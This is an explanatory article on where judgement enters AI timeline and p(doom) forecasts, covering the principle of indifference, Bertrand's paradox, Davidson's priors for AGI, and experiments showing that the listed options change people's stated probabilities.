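# How Experts Choose the Percentages in AI Timeline Forecasts, and Why They Are Often Round or Evenly Spread

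## Where judgement enters an AI timeline forecast

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the work of a company's programmers. Forecasters usually give a percentage chance for each of several dates, such as 2030 and 2035, rather than naming a single year. Those percentages are based partly on measurements, such as how much AI tools speed up programming, and partly on numbers that somebody chose because they seemed about right.

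A forecast from August 2026 contains both parts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. They defined this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Halstead's own estimate, assuming that only technical limits hold progress back, was a 60 per cent chance of arrival by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. He then extended the forecast to an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

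| Number in Halstead's forecast | Its role | Its origin |
|---|---|---|
| 70% by January 2030, nearly 90% by January 2035 | Output of the group's computer model | Calculation, from inputs that mix data and guesses |
| Weights on three methods of extrapolation | Each method's share in the model's output | Judgement |
| 60% and 80% | Final forecast for the Automated Coder | Judgement |
| No limit, ten years, five years or two years, all equally likely | Longest gap allowed between the Automated Coder and the expert-level AI | Judgement |
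| 25%, six months | Share of simulated futures in which that gap gets a minimum length, and the minimum | Judgement |

Halstead lowered the model's figures because they felt "too confident". His reasons include rough input data and factors nobody has thought of, but he did not calculate the ten-point cut from them. The cut nearly doubles the chance that the Automated Coder will not have arrived by January 2035, from a little over 10 per cent to 20.

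### Basic terms

Halstead's 60 per cent is a subjective probability, a number that states how strongly a person expects something and is not calculated from frequencies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast such numbers with two other kinds of estimate in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from AI as Normal Technology that they reposted during the debates of 2026. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Scientists estimating the risk of an asteroid impact can use physics as well as the record of past events. A forecaster of unprecedented AI has no close set of past cases and no tested theory, and so has to rely on personal expectation, however well informed.

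Elicitation is the procedure for asking someone for a probability, including the wording, the options and the answer format. In a fixed-years question, the respondent is given a date and supplies the percentage, as in "How likely is an Automated Coder by January 2030?" In a fixed-probabilities question, the respondent is given a percentage and supplies the date, as in "By what year do you think it is 50 per cent likely?"

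A probability distribution shows how likely a person thinks each possible date is. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50 per cent by mid-2032 and 90 per cent by 2085. His median, the date with half the probability on either side, is therefore mid-2032. A reader given only the median would not know that his 90 per cent date is half a century later. Survey reports also use "the median expert" to mean the person whose answer is in the middle when all the answers are put in order. If five people answer 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90 per cent, the median answer is 50 per cent.

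Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about seven of every ten days for which they give a 70 per cent chance of rain. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that AI experts have no record of scored forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. The experts' extensive knowledge of AI systems does not show whether their probabilities for AGI are well calibrated.

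### Survey answers, model inputs and final adjustments

Judgement is easiest to see in a survey, where the percentage or the date is itself the respondent's answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they expect this if it happens. The median expert put the probability at 80 per cent. The experts' figures for the timing, assuming it happens, were 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065.

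Several other percentages in the same question are thresholds that its writers chose to define AGI, not forecasts. The Institute's definition requires a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2050 figure is a median that assumes the event happens this century, though readers can easily mistake it for an unconditional one. Since the panel allows a 20 per cent chance that the event does not happen this century, the probability by 2050 is closer to 40 per cent (80 per cent of 50). This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.

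Models take in judgement through their parameters, the numbers that someone must fill in before the calculation can run. The AI Futures Project states that only some of the values in its model rest on data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". Its August update includes a simplified version with three parameters, small enough to work through by hand. "Uplift" is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Daniel Kokotajlo assumes that the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a constant interval. If *d* is that interval, *U₀* the uplift today and *U* the uplift of an Automated Coder, then:

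waiting time = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*U₀* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses are *d* = 5 months, *U₀* = 2 and *U* = 20. The quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

Evidence informs each guess but does not settle its value. For present uplift, Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a study by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. He also cites an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic in which the average answer was 4. Using 4 in the formula shortens the wait to 13 months and moves the date to the autumn of 2027, while using 1.04 lengthens the wait to 44 months and moves the date to the spring of 2030. He chose the doubling time in a similar way. Anthropic's surveys imply about two months, or about three and a half after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo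 settled on five, partly out of deference to two researchers he respects, whose "subjective sense" is that the doubling is slower.

A model can also contain mixture weights, which are the percentages a modeller gives to rival models or curves before averaging their results. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from uplift, from AI company revenue and from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and each author chooses how much weight to give each method. The authors give uplift the most weight because, they say, the level corresponding to an Automated Coder is clearer for uplift than for the other two measures. This is a sensible reason to rank uplift first, but it doesn't determine whether its share should be 45 or 70 per cent.

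Once the model has run, its authors may still change its result, as with Halstead's cut. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had in mind an earlier case in which a model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, he forecast 2030 instead, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate. This is weak evidence for adjusting a model's result, since the milestone had not arrived and he was comparing one forecast with his own newer opinion. Kokotajlo hardly changed the model's result in August 2026. He moved it one month earlier to allow for a separate comparison, in which real events were running at about 75 per cent of the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario. He also became slightly more confident because all three methods had produced similar dates.

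That agreement is weaker evidence if the forecasters already had an answer in mind when they chose the inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but they concede that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simplified model's output before he set his uplift parameters.

### Rounding, equal splits and plain error

Different errors in judged percentages can look alike. One is rounding, where a forecaster who believes the probability is 63 per cent may write 60. Rounding to the nearest ten shifts her answer by at most five points, which matters little near the middle of the scale but a good deal near the ends, where a belief of 4 per cent becomes zero.

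Someone who knows little about a question with four possible answers may start from 25 per cent for each and adjust too little or not at all. The resulting distortion depends on how many options the question's author listed, and it can be far larger than the distortion from rounding. Halstead puts a quarter of the probability on each of his four limits on the gap between the Automated Coder and expert-level AI. He may find them equally likely, but he gives a reason only for having a limit, not for weighting the four equally, so a reader cannot tell whether he considered the weights or defaulted to them.

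A forecaster who reasons her way to 63.4 per cent and reports it to the decimal avoids both problems, but she may still misunderstand what limits AI progress. A rough "about 60" may come from someone who understands those limits well.

It is seldom possible to tell from a single published figure which of these has happened. An answer of 50 per cent could be a rounded 48, an equal split between yes and no, or exactly what the person believes. An answer of 33 per cent does not look round, but it could be an equal split among three options. Researchers can detect rounding in a large collection of answers if 40 and 50 are common and 43 is rare. To detect a pull towards an equal split, they have to change the list of options and see whether the answers change too. To detect error about the world, they need many outcomes, because one event failing to occur does not refute a forecast of 60 per cent.

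### The "p(doom)" debate of 2026

Few people outside the field met percentages of this kind until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Researchers call a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". A p(doom) concerns whether a catastrophe happens rather than when, but one with a deadline depends partly on a timeline, because AI cannot kill everyone within ten years unless it becomes capable of doing so in that time.

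The deadline attached to a percentage can change when other people repeat the forecast. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's words correctly but then restated them as a chance of destruction by 2030. The summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reads "this decade", while the article below it reads "within the next decade". Both changes shortened the period from ten years to about four but left the 10 per cent unchanged. Speakers also apply their percentages to different events. Axios set Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent for human extinction beside the 25 per cent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives to things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

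Axios added that inside a laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Most people hear it as they would hear the failure rate of an aircraft. Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" in an interview, but also said that nobody really knows how to produce a sensible estimate. Harford (2026) reports the remark in *The problem with P(doom)* and recalls the usual remedy for vague predictions, which is to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is not a useful way to test a forecast of human extinction. He also cites a project in which AI forecasting systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5 per cent. Hubinger's figure is more than twice as high, for a worse event in a shorter time, so both cannot be right, and rounding is much too small to explain the gap.

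Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on p(doom) figures, because no validated method produces them. They object only to forecasts of existential risk, not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Timeline forecasts are somewhat better grounded because forecasters can extrapolate trends, though Kokotajlo's three guesses show how much the trends leave to judgement.

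A judged percentage inside a timeline forecast made news in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) built on that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected an AI able to replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but kept his probability for 2027 below 50 per cent. Outsiders can do little to settle this disagreement. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report (Mother Jones, *The AI safety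 community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

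## The principle of indifference: why an equal split depends on the list of options

Halstead gave each of his four limits on the gap between the Automated Coder and the expert-level AI a probability of 25 per cent. The traditional justification for an equal split is the principle of indifference. If a question has *n* possible answers, exactly one of them is true, and nobody has a reason to favour any of them, then according to the principle each answer has a probability of 1/*n*. A set of answers that covers every possibility without overlap is called a partition. The value 1/*n* is an ignorance prior, meaning the probability a person starts from when nothing favours one option over another.

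Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known early version of the principle in 1814, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). He defined an event's probability as the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number of all possible cases, counting only cases "whose existence we are equally uncertain of". Three of a die's six faces are even, so the probability of an even number is 3/6. Critics found the definition circular, since being equally uncertain about the six faces seems to mean just giving them equal probabilities. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its present name in 1921, instead worded it in terms of having no known reason to prefer one alternative over another.

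A person can lack such a reason because she has no evidence at all, or because her evidence supports every option equally. Dice are an example of the second case. The philosopher of science John Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them hard, so that each face has the same chance. The figure of 1/6 comes from knowledge of dice rather than ignorance about them. An AI forecaster is in neither position, because she has plenty of evidence, but there is no obvious set of dates that it supports equally.

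### The same event in different lists

A forecaster who applies the principle to the arrival of advanced AI can get very different probabilities for the same event.

| Options listed | Probability of arrival by 2040 |
|---|---|
| By 2040; not by 2040 | 1/2 |
| By 2040; 2041 to 2060; 2061 to 2100; later or never | 1/4 |
| By 2040; 2041 to 2060; 2061 to 2100; after 2100; never | 1/5 |
| By 2030; 2031 to 2040; after 2040 or never | 2/3 |

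The probability falls when the question's author divides the years after 2040 into more options and rises when the author does the same to the years before 2040, even though the information about AI is the same in every row.

Defenders of the principle argue that an unequal split would imply knowledge the forecaster doesn't have, but an equal split over one list is an unequal split over another. A forecaster who gives 25 per cent to each option in the second row has given 75 per cent to "not by 2040", making it three times as likely as arrival by that date. If she also has no reason to favour either answer to the yes-or-no question, the principle requires her to give "not by 2040" 50 per cent as well. Terrence Fine made the general point in 1973 that someone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is just as ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions. Some critics conclude that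 such a person should give a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

Keynes himself criticized the unrestricted principle. In *A Treatise on Probability* he imagined someone who knows nothing about the sizes of countries. That person has no more reason to think a man comes from France than from Great Britain, from Ireland, or from the British Isles as a whole. The principle therefore makes France exactly as likely as each of the three, which is impossible because the British Isles include both Great Britain and Ireland. Keynes proposed applying the principle only to alternatives that cannot be split into further alternatives of the same kind. This restriction works for the faces of a die but helps little with dates, because anyone can split "2041 to 2060" into two decades, and each decade into years.

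### Spreading probability over a quantity

In 1889, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a series of related paradoxes about quantities that vary continuously. In a common modern version, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and a forecaster has to give the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less. If she spreads her probability evenly over the length of the side, the answer is 1/2. A cube with a half-foot side has faces of a quarter of a square foot, so an even spread over the area of a face gives 1/4. Its volume is an eighth of a cubic foot, so an even spread over volume gives 1/8. The cubes are the same in all three cases, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer one measure to another.

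The same problem arises in forecasts based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train an AI system. Suppose a forecaster believes that advanced AI will need somewhere between 10²⁵ and 10³⁵ operations, and wants the probability that it needs fewer than 10³⁰. Spreading her probability evenly over the number of operations gives:

(10³⁰ − 10²⁵) / (10³⁵ − 10²⁵) ≈ 0.00001, or about 1 in 100,000

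She could instead spread it evenly over the logarithm, which here is the exponent, so that each tenfold increase gets the same share:

(30 − 25) / (35 − 25) = 1/2

One answer is about 50,000 times the other. The even spread over operations puts 90 per cent of the probability above 10³⁴, because nine-tenths of the numbers in the range are above that point, while the logarithmic spread puts 10 per cent there.

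Most forecasters would find the logarithmic version more sensible, and they may have good reason to, such as a belief that each tenfold increase in compute yields about the same amount of progress. But that belief is a claim about AI that could be false, and it doesn't follow from knowing nothing. The result also depends on the limits of the range. If the forecaster raises the upper limit from 10³⁵ to 10⁴⁵, the probability under the logarithmic spread falls from 1/2 to 1/4, although she has learned nothing about what happens below 10³⁰.

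### Attempts to repair the principle

The physicist E. T. Jaynes championed a generalisation called the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on is

−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

and it is larger when the probabilities are more even. The method is to consider every set of probabilities that fits what the forecaster knows and pick the one with the highest entropy. Its advantage over a plain equal split is that it can use partial knowledge. If she has grounds for a 40 per cent chance of arrival by 2040 and knows nothing else, the method gives 20 per cent to each of the other three options in the four-option list. Without that knowledge, it gives 25 per cent to each of the four, or 50 per cent to each answer if the list has only two. The forecaster still has to supply the list.

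For an endless series of years, she also has to supply a constraint, such as an average waiting time, because the years cannot all have the same probability. Any equal positive share, however small, would eventually add up to more than 100 per cent. If she fixes the average at 30 years, maximum entropy gives arrival a constant 1/30 chance each year if it has not already happened, and so a 38 per cent chance between 2027 and 2040. If she fixes it at 100 years, the chance over the same period is 13 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no general theory settles which constraint to use.

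Jaynes also proposed an invariance condition, under which two versions of a problem that rest on the same knowledge must receive the same probabilities. In the compute example, a forecaster with no idea of the scale involved might think that multiplying every possible requirement by ten leaves her problem unchanged, which leads to the logarithmic spread. Another might think that adding a fixed number of operations leaves the problem unchanged, which leads to the even spread over operations. The condition gives a definite answer once someone decides which changes make no difference, but that decision is much of what was in dispute. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel concludes in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that Jaynes's solution and a rival one by Marinoff both fail, and that the paradox still refutes the general principle.

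In physics, the right way to count cases depends on the particles. Suppose two particles can each be in state A or state B. Counting the particles separately gives four cases, so an equal split gives a probability of 1/4 that both are in A. Treating them as interchangeable leaves three cases (both in A, both in B, one in each), so the probability becomes 1/3. For photons, 1/3 is correct. Electrons cannot share a state, so for them the probability is zero. Each count can look natural beforehand, and physicists could not have worked out by reasoning alone which one applies to which particles.

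Laplace's rule of succession uses a record of past attempts. Imagine a series of trials with a constant but unknown chance of success, and suppose that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After *N* successes in a row, the probability of another is

(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

Someone who has seen the sun rise three times, and knows nothing else about it, should therefore give a probability of 4/5 to a fourth sunrise. The rule works as if she had also seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After *N* failures in a row, the probability of a success is 1/(*N* + 2). To use the rule, the forecaster has to decide what counts as a trial and when the trials began, and accept the equal split over possible values of the unknown chance. Before any trials, that split makes success and failure equally likely.

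### Davidson's priors for AI timelines

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021), who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tested how far this kind of reasoning could help set a starting probability for AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Every year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet.

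Davidson began with Laplace's rule, counting each calendar year as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. Multiplying the chances of failure for the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 gives 65/81, or about 80 per cent. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20 per cent.

He then showed why nobody should trust this figure. The rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in the first year of trying and a 91 per cent chance of building it within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83 per cent if a trial lasts two years and rising to 99 per cent if it lasts a month. The result again depends on how the options are listed, because the rule gives the first trial a 50 per cent chance of success whether it lasts a month or two years, though success within a month is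 a much bolder prediction.

Davidson's replacement has adjustable inputs. The probability of success in the next trial is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

where 1/*N* is the probability of success on the very first trial, *n* is the number of failures so far, and *v* is a number of imaginary or "virtual" successes that controls how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. Davidson preferred *N* = 300 and *v* = 1. After 64 failures this gives a 1/364 chance for the next year and a 4 per cent chance by 2036.

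He chose 1/300 by comparing AGI with other achievements. The comparison with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build gave values from 1/3000 to 1/50. Famous mathematical conjectures have had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. He called all these arguments "fairly weak" and considered anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. The method does remove the problem with months and years. A first-trial probability of 1/300 amounts to a 25 per cent chance of success within the first 100 years of effort, and once he fixes that figure, dividing the century into months instead of years makes little difference. He has replaced an equal split with a judgement about a century of research, for which there is at least some historical evidence.

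The choice of first year still affects the result:

| First year of trials | AGI by 2036, if the first-trial probability is 1/300 | AGI by 2036, if it is 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.8% | 12% |
| 1956 | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| 1650 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.22% |

Each of these dates has an argument for it. Computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around 2000. Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols around 1650, and people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. Starting in 5000 BC adds thousands of failures, but Davidson argues that an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one because technology advanced so slowly. When he weights the years by technological progress, the 0.22 per cent in the 1/300 column rises to 3.1 per cent, so most of the apparent effect of the ancient start came from counting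 all years equally.

Changing what counts as a trial has a larger effect. Davidson's central estimate is 4 per cent when a trial is a calendar year, 8 per cent when it is a 1 per cent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and 15 per cent when it is a 1 per cent increase in the compute behind the largest AI system. Research effort and compute were growing quickly, so many more of these trials would take place by 2036. The compute figure is also higher because he gave half the weight in that case to a late starting date. He used percentage increases because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would need. The same reasoning favours the logarithm in the compute example.

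To combine the three definitions, Davidson gave each an initial weight of 30 per cent and put the remaining 10 per cent on AGI being impossible. His overall estimate was 8 per cent by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1 to 18 per cent. The result of an equal split depends on how the definitions are grouped. If research effort and compute were grouped as "inputs" and given the same combined weight as calendar time, the average of his slightly revised central figures of 4, 8 and 13 per cent would fall from just over 8 per cent to just over 7, leaving out the possibility that AGI is impossible. The grouping makes little difference here because the three figures are fairly close together. Davidson weighted the definitions equally because the research and compute definitions use more information but depend on more speculation, and he thought these considerations roughly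 cancelled out.

The 8 per cent is not comparable with the forecasts of 2026, because Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about what AI systems can do. His report remains useful because it shows which choices change the answer. He came away suspicious of priors justified by simplicity or symmetry, and he recommends basing a prior on comparable cases wherever possible. He also warns against spreading probability evenly up to a final date or amount unless there is a reason for that limit. When he spread it evenly over the logarithm of compute, he based the upper limit on an estimate of the computation in animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. That estimate could be badly wrong, but other people can examine and dispute it.

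### When an equal split is justified

An equal split is justified only if the list of options is justified. For dice, the justification is the shape of the cube. For photons it is experimental evidence, and for AI it would have to be a claim about how progress happens, such as that each tenfold increase in compute is equally likely to be enough. If Halstead had added a limit of 20 years to his four options and given all five the same probability, the probability of "no limit" would have dropped from 25 to 20 per cent. To justify the 25 per cent, he would need a reason for choosing those four options, or direct evidence about the probability of each.

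This does not make his 25 per cent wrong. A forecaster can consistently believe that four options are equally likely, provided she keeps the same beliefs when someone groups the options differently. If she gives 25 per cent to arrival by 2040 in a list of four, she should also give 25 per cent when asked only whether AI will arrive by 2040. Probability theory requires this consistency, but only experiments can show whether people, including AI experts, achieve it.

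## Experiments on how listed options change judged probabilities

Psychologists test whether people's probabilities are consistent by dividing the same possible outcomes into different lists and showing each list to a different group. If the groups give different probabilities to the same event, their judgements show partition dependence.

### Missing options in a fault tree

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports an early experiment of this kind. It used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a breakdown into branches, to show why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design and gives the main figures. One group of college students saw six named causes plus "All Other Problems", while two other groups saw only three of those causes plus the same final option. The instructions warned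 every group that the named causes probably did not cover everything. Each student then estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by a car failing to start were due to each option.

| Cause | Full list (93 students) | First short list (29 students) | Second short list (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
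| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Share for "all other problems" that would match the full list | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the first short list assigned 14 per cent to "all other problems", but the full-list group's answers imply about 47 per cent. Most of the missing share went to the causes still on the list, with battery trouble rising from 26 to 43 per cent. A second experiment produced the same result, and people in it who saw a short list also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all.

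A pull towards an equal split cannot explain all of this. Each short list had four options, so an equal share was 25 per cent. If the students had started from 25 and moved part of the way towards 47 or 61, they would have finished above 25, but both groups finished below it. They probably failed to think of the causes left off their list, as Slovic and colleagues concluded. They may also have treated "all other problems" as a small remainder instead of an option like the rest. Timeline forecasters face a similar catch-all category when they allow for factors nobody has thought of, as Halstead did when he lowered his model's figures.

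In their 1978 experiments, Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch of the tree more important when it was split into two separate branches than when it was shown whole.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation for results like these. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If *s*(A) is the support for a description A and *s*(B) is the support for the alternative, then:

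judged probability of A = *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)]

A detailed description of an event usually has more support than a general description of the same event. Suppose someone is judging whether AI progress will stall this decade, and "progress stalls" has a support of 2 while "progress continues" has a support of 3. She gives a stall a probability of 2/5, or 40 per cent. If she is instead asked about a stall caused by a shortage of chips, a shortage of data, new laws or anything else, the support for a stall might rise to 3 and her probability to 50 per cent. If "progress stalls" is left as it was and several ways progress could continue are listed, the support for continued progress might rise to 4, and her probability of a stall would fall to 33 per cent.

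Tversky and Koehler call this kind of rewording "unpacking". Their experiments confirmed that unpacking an event raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it. They also found that people's probabilities for two complementary events add up to about 100 per cent, while separate judgements of three or more options add up to more. The formula gives a total above 100 per cent when a vague description has less support than its parts combined. Suppose A, B and C each have a support of 2, but "not A" has a support of 3 rather than 4. Someone who considers A alone gives it 2/5, or 40 per cent. If she judges B and C in the same way, her three answers total 120 per cent. In the experiments, the excess over 100 per cent was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, such as how many cases in 100.

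People who are asked about the arrival of advanced AI one period at a time can also give probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Requiring the answers to total 100 per cent hides the excess, but respondents may still give too much probability to the periods that the question describes in most detail.

### Two wordings of the same question

A longer list usually contains more detail, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to the detail or to the number of options. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, avoided this problem by changing only the wording of a question. They asked some people for the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week", which suggests two possibilities, Sunday being hotter or not. An equal split between them gives 1/2. They asked others for the probability that "the hottest day of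 the week will be Sunday", which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day. An equal split then gives 1/7. Both wordings describe the same event, and neither gives any information about the weather.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, gathered the original figures before repeating four of the experiments. In one, 94 people answered questions about the weather, a women's lacrosse league and the 30 companies in the Dow Jones share index. The share of answers that matched an equal split over all the days, teams or companies was 19 per cent with the two-way wording and 49 per cent with the many-way wording. Fox and Rottenstreich allowed for rounding, so they counted both 0.14 and 0.15 as 1/7. The share of answers at 1/2 fell from 19 per cent with the two-way wording to 8 per cent with the many-way wording.

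These figures could also mean that asking which day will be hottest simply makes people give lower numbers. Fox and Rottenstreich therefore asked 42 people about the chance that next week's warmest day would fall between Monday and Friday. An even split across the seven days, as in the many-way wording, gives five out of seven, or 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an even split between two outcomes. The average answer was 61 per cent with the two-way wording and 72 per cent with the many-way wording.

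People in those experiments had almost no useful information, but the effect also appeared in another experiment where people had some. In that experiment, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter for K.T., who was applying to a company that planned to make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants. The letter described her as cheerful, bright and hard-working but somewhat set in her ways. The median judged probability of an offer was 40 per cent with the two-way wording and 23 per cent with the many-way wording.

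The last experiment tested decisions by asking 144 people to choose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if General Motors shares rose by more than any others in the index. Randomly selected participants received the money. Of the people given the two-way wording, 23 per cent chose the bet, compared with 11 per cent of those given the many-way wording. This was the least secure of the results, because it only just passed the usual statistical threshold, on a test that looked for a difference in only one direction.

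*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that partition dependence also affects the lower and upper limits people give when asked for a range instead of a single number.

### A formula for the pull towards an equal split

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggested that people begin by giving every listed option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. A weighted average expresses the idea:

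*P* = λ(1/*n*) + (1 − λ)*s*

*P* is the probability a person states, *n* is the number of options, and *s* is the probability she would state based on her evidence alone. λ (lambda) is how strongly the list affects her answer, from 0 if she ignores the list to 1 if she ignores her evidence. Clemen and Ulu (2008) used a linear model of this kind in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* to look for ways to reduce the bias.

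Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 10 per cent chance of some event, and λ is 0.4. If the event is one of two options, she states:

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%

If it is one of five options, she states:

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%

Her evidence is the same in both cases, but the first answer is nearly twice the second.

The formula also applies to dates, and Fox and Clemen found partition dependence for continuous quantities, where the options are ranges. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 40 per cent chance that advanced AI arrives by 2040. With λ at 0.4 and only two options, "by 2040" and "after 2040 or never", she gives arrival by 2040 a probability of 44 per cent. If the question divides the years up to 2040 into "by 2030", "2031 to 2035" and "2036 to 2040", her answers for those periods total 54 per cent. Dividing the years after 2040 instead would lower her probability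 of arrival by 2040.

One answer, such as Halstead's 25 per cent for each of four limits, is not enough to work out λ. Researchers can estimate λ by asking similar groups about the same event with different lists. The evidence term is then the same on average and cancels out, leaving:

λ = (difference between the average answers) / (difference between the equal splits)

### A larger replication with weaker results

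Ding and Feldman submitted their methods for review before collecting data. They recruited 603 American adults online, several times as many as in any of the original experiments, whose participants were undergraduates and business students. Each person answered all the questions in either the two-way or the many-way wording. Ding and Feldman also replaced General Motors, which had left the share index, with IBM, and told people that the lacrosse league had seven teams.

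| Event | Equal split suggested by each wording | Average answer, two-way wording | Average answer, many-way wording | λ implied by the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% or 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 50% or 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 0.08 |
| IBM has the biggest rise in the index | 50% or 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% | 0.04 |
| Warmest day falls on a weekday | 50% or 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% | 0.47 |
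| K.T. receives a job offer | 50% or 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% | 0.31 |

All five averages differ in the expected direction, but the differences for lacrosse and IBM are small enough to be due to chance. A second test, which compares the rankings of individual answers instead of the averages, found a statistically significant difference for lacrosse but not for IBM. The bet on a share price also failed to replicate. With the two-way wording, 21 per cent of people chose IBM, compared with 24 per cent with the many-way wording. This difference was statistically insignificant and opposite to the expected direction. Nobody received winnings this time, which may have changed how carefully people chose.

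Ding and Feldman compared eleven effect sizes with the originals. They classed one as consistent with the original, seven as smaller but in the same direction, and three as showing no clear effect. One of the seven, for the average lacrosse answer, has a margin of error that includes zero, so by their own rule it should be classed as showing no clear effect. The eleven effect sizes are not independent, because each of the five probability questions appears twice, once for the average answer and once for the share of answers near the equal split. Ding and Feldman called the replication mostly successful, although they had not decided in advance how to count an experiment in which only two of three questions showed the effect.

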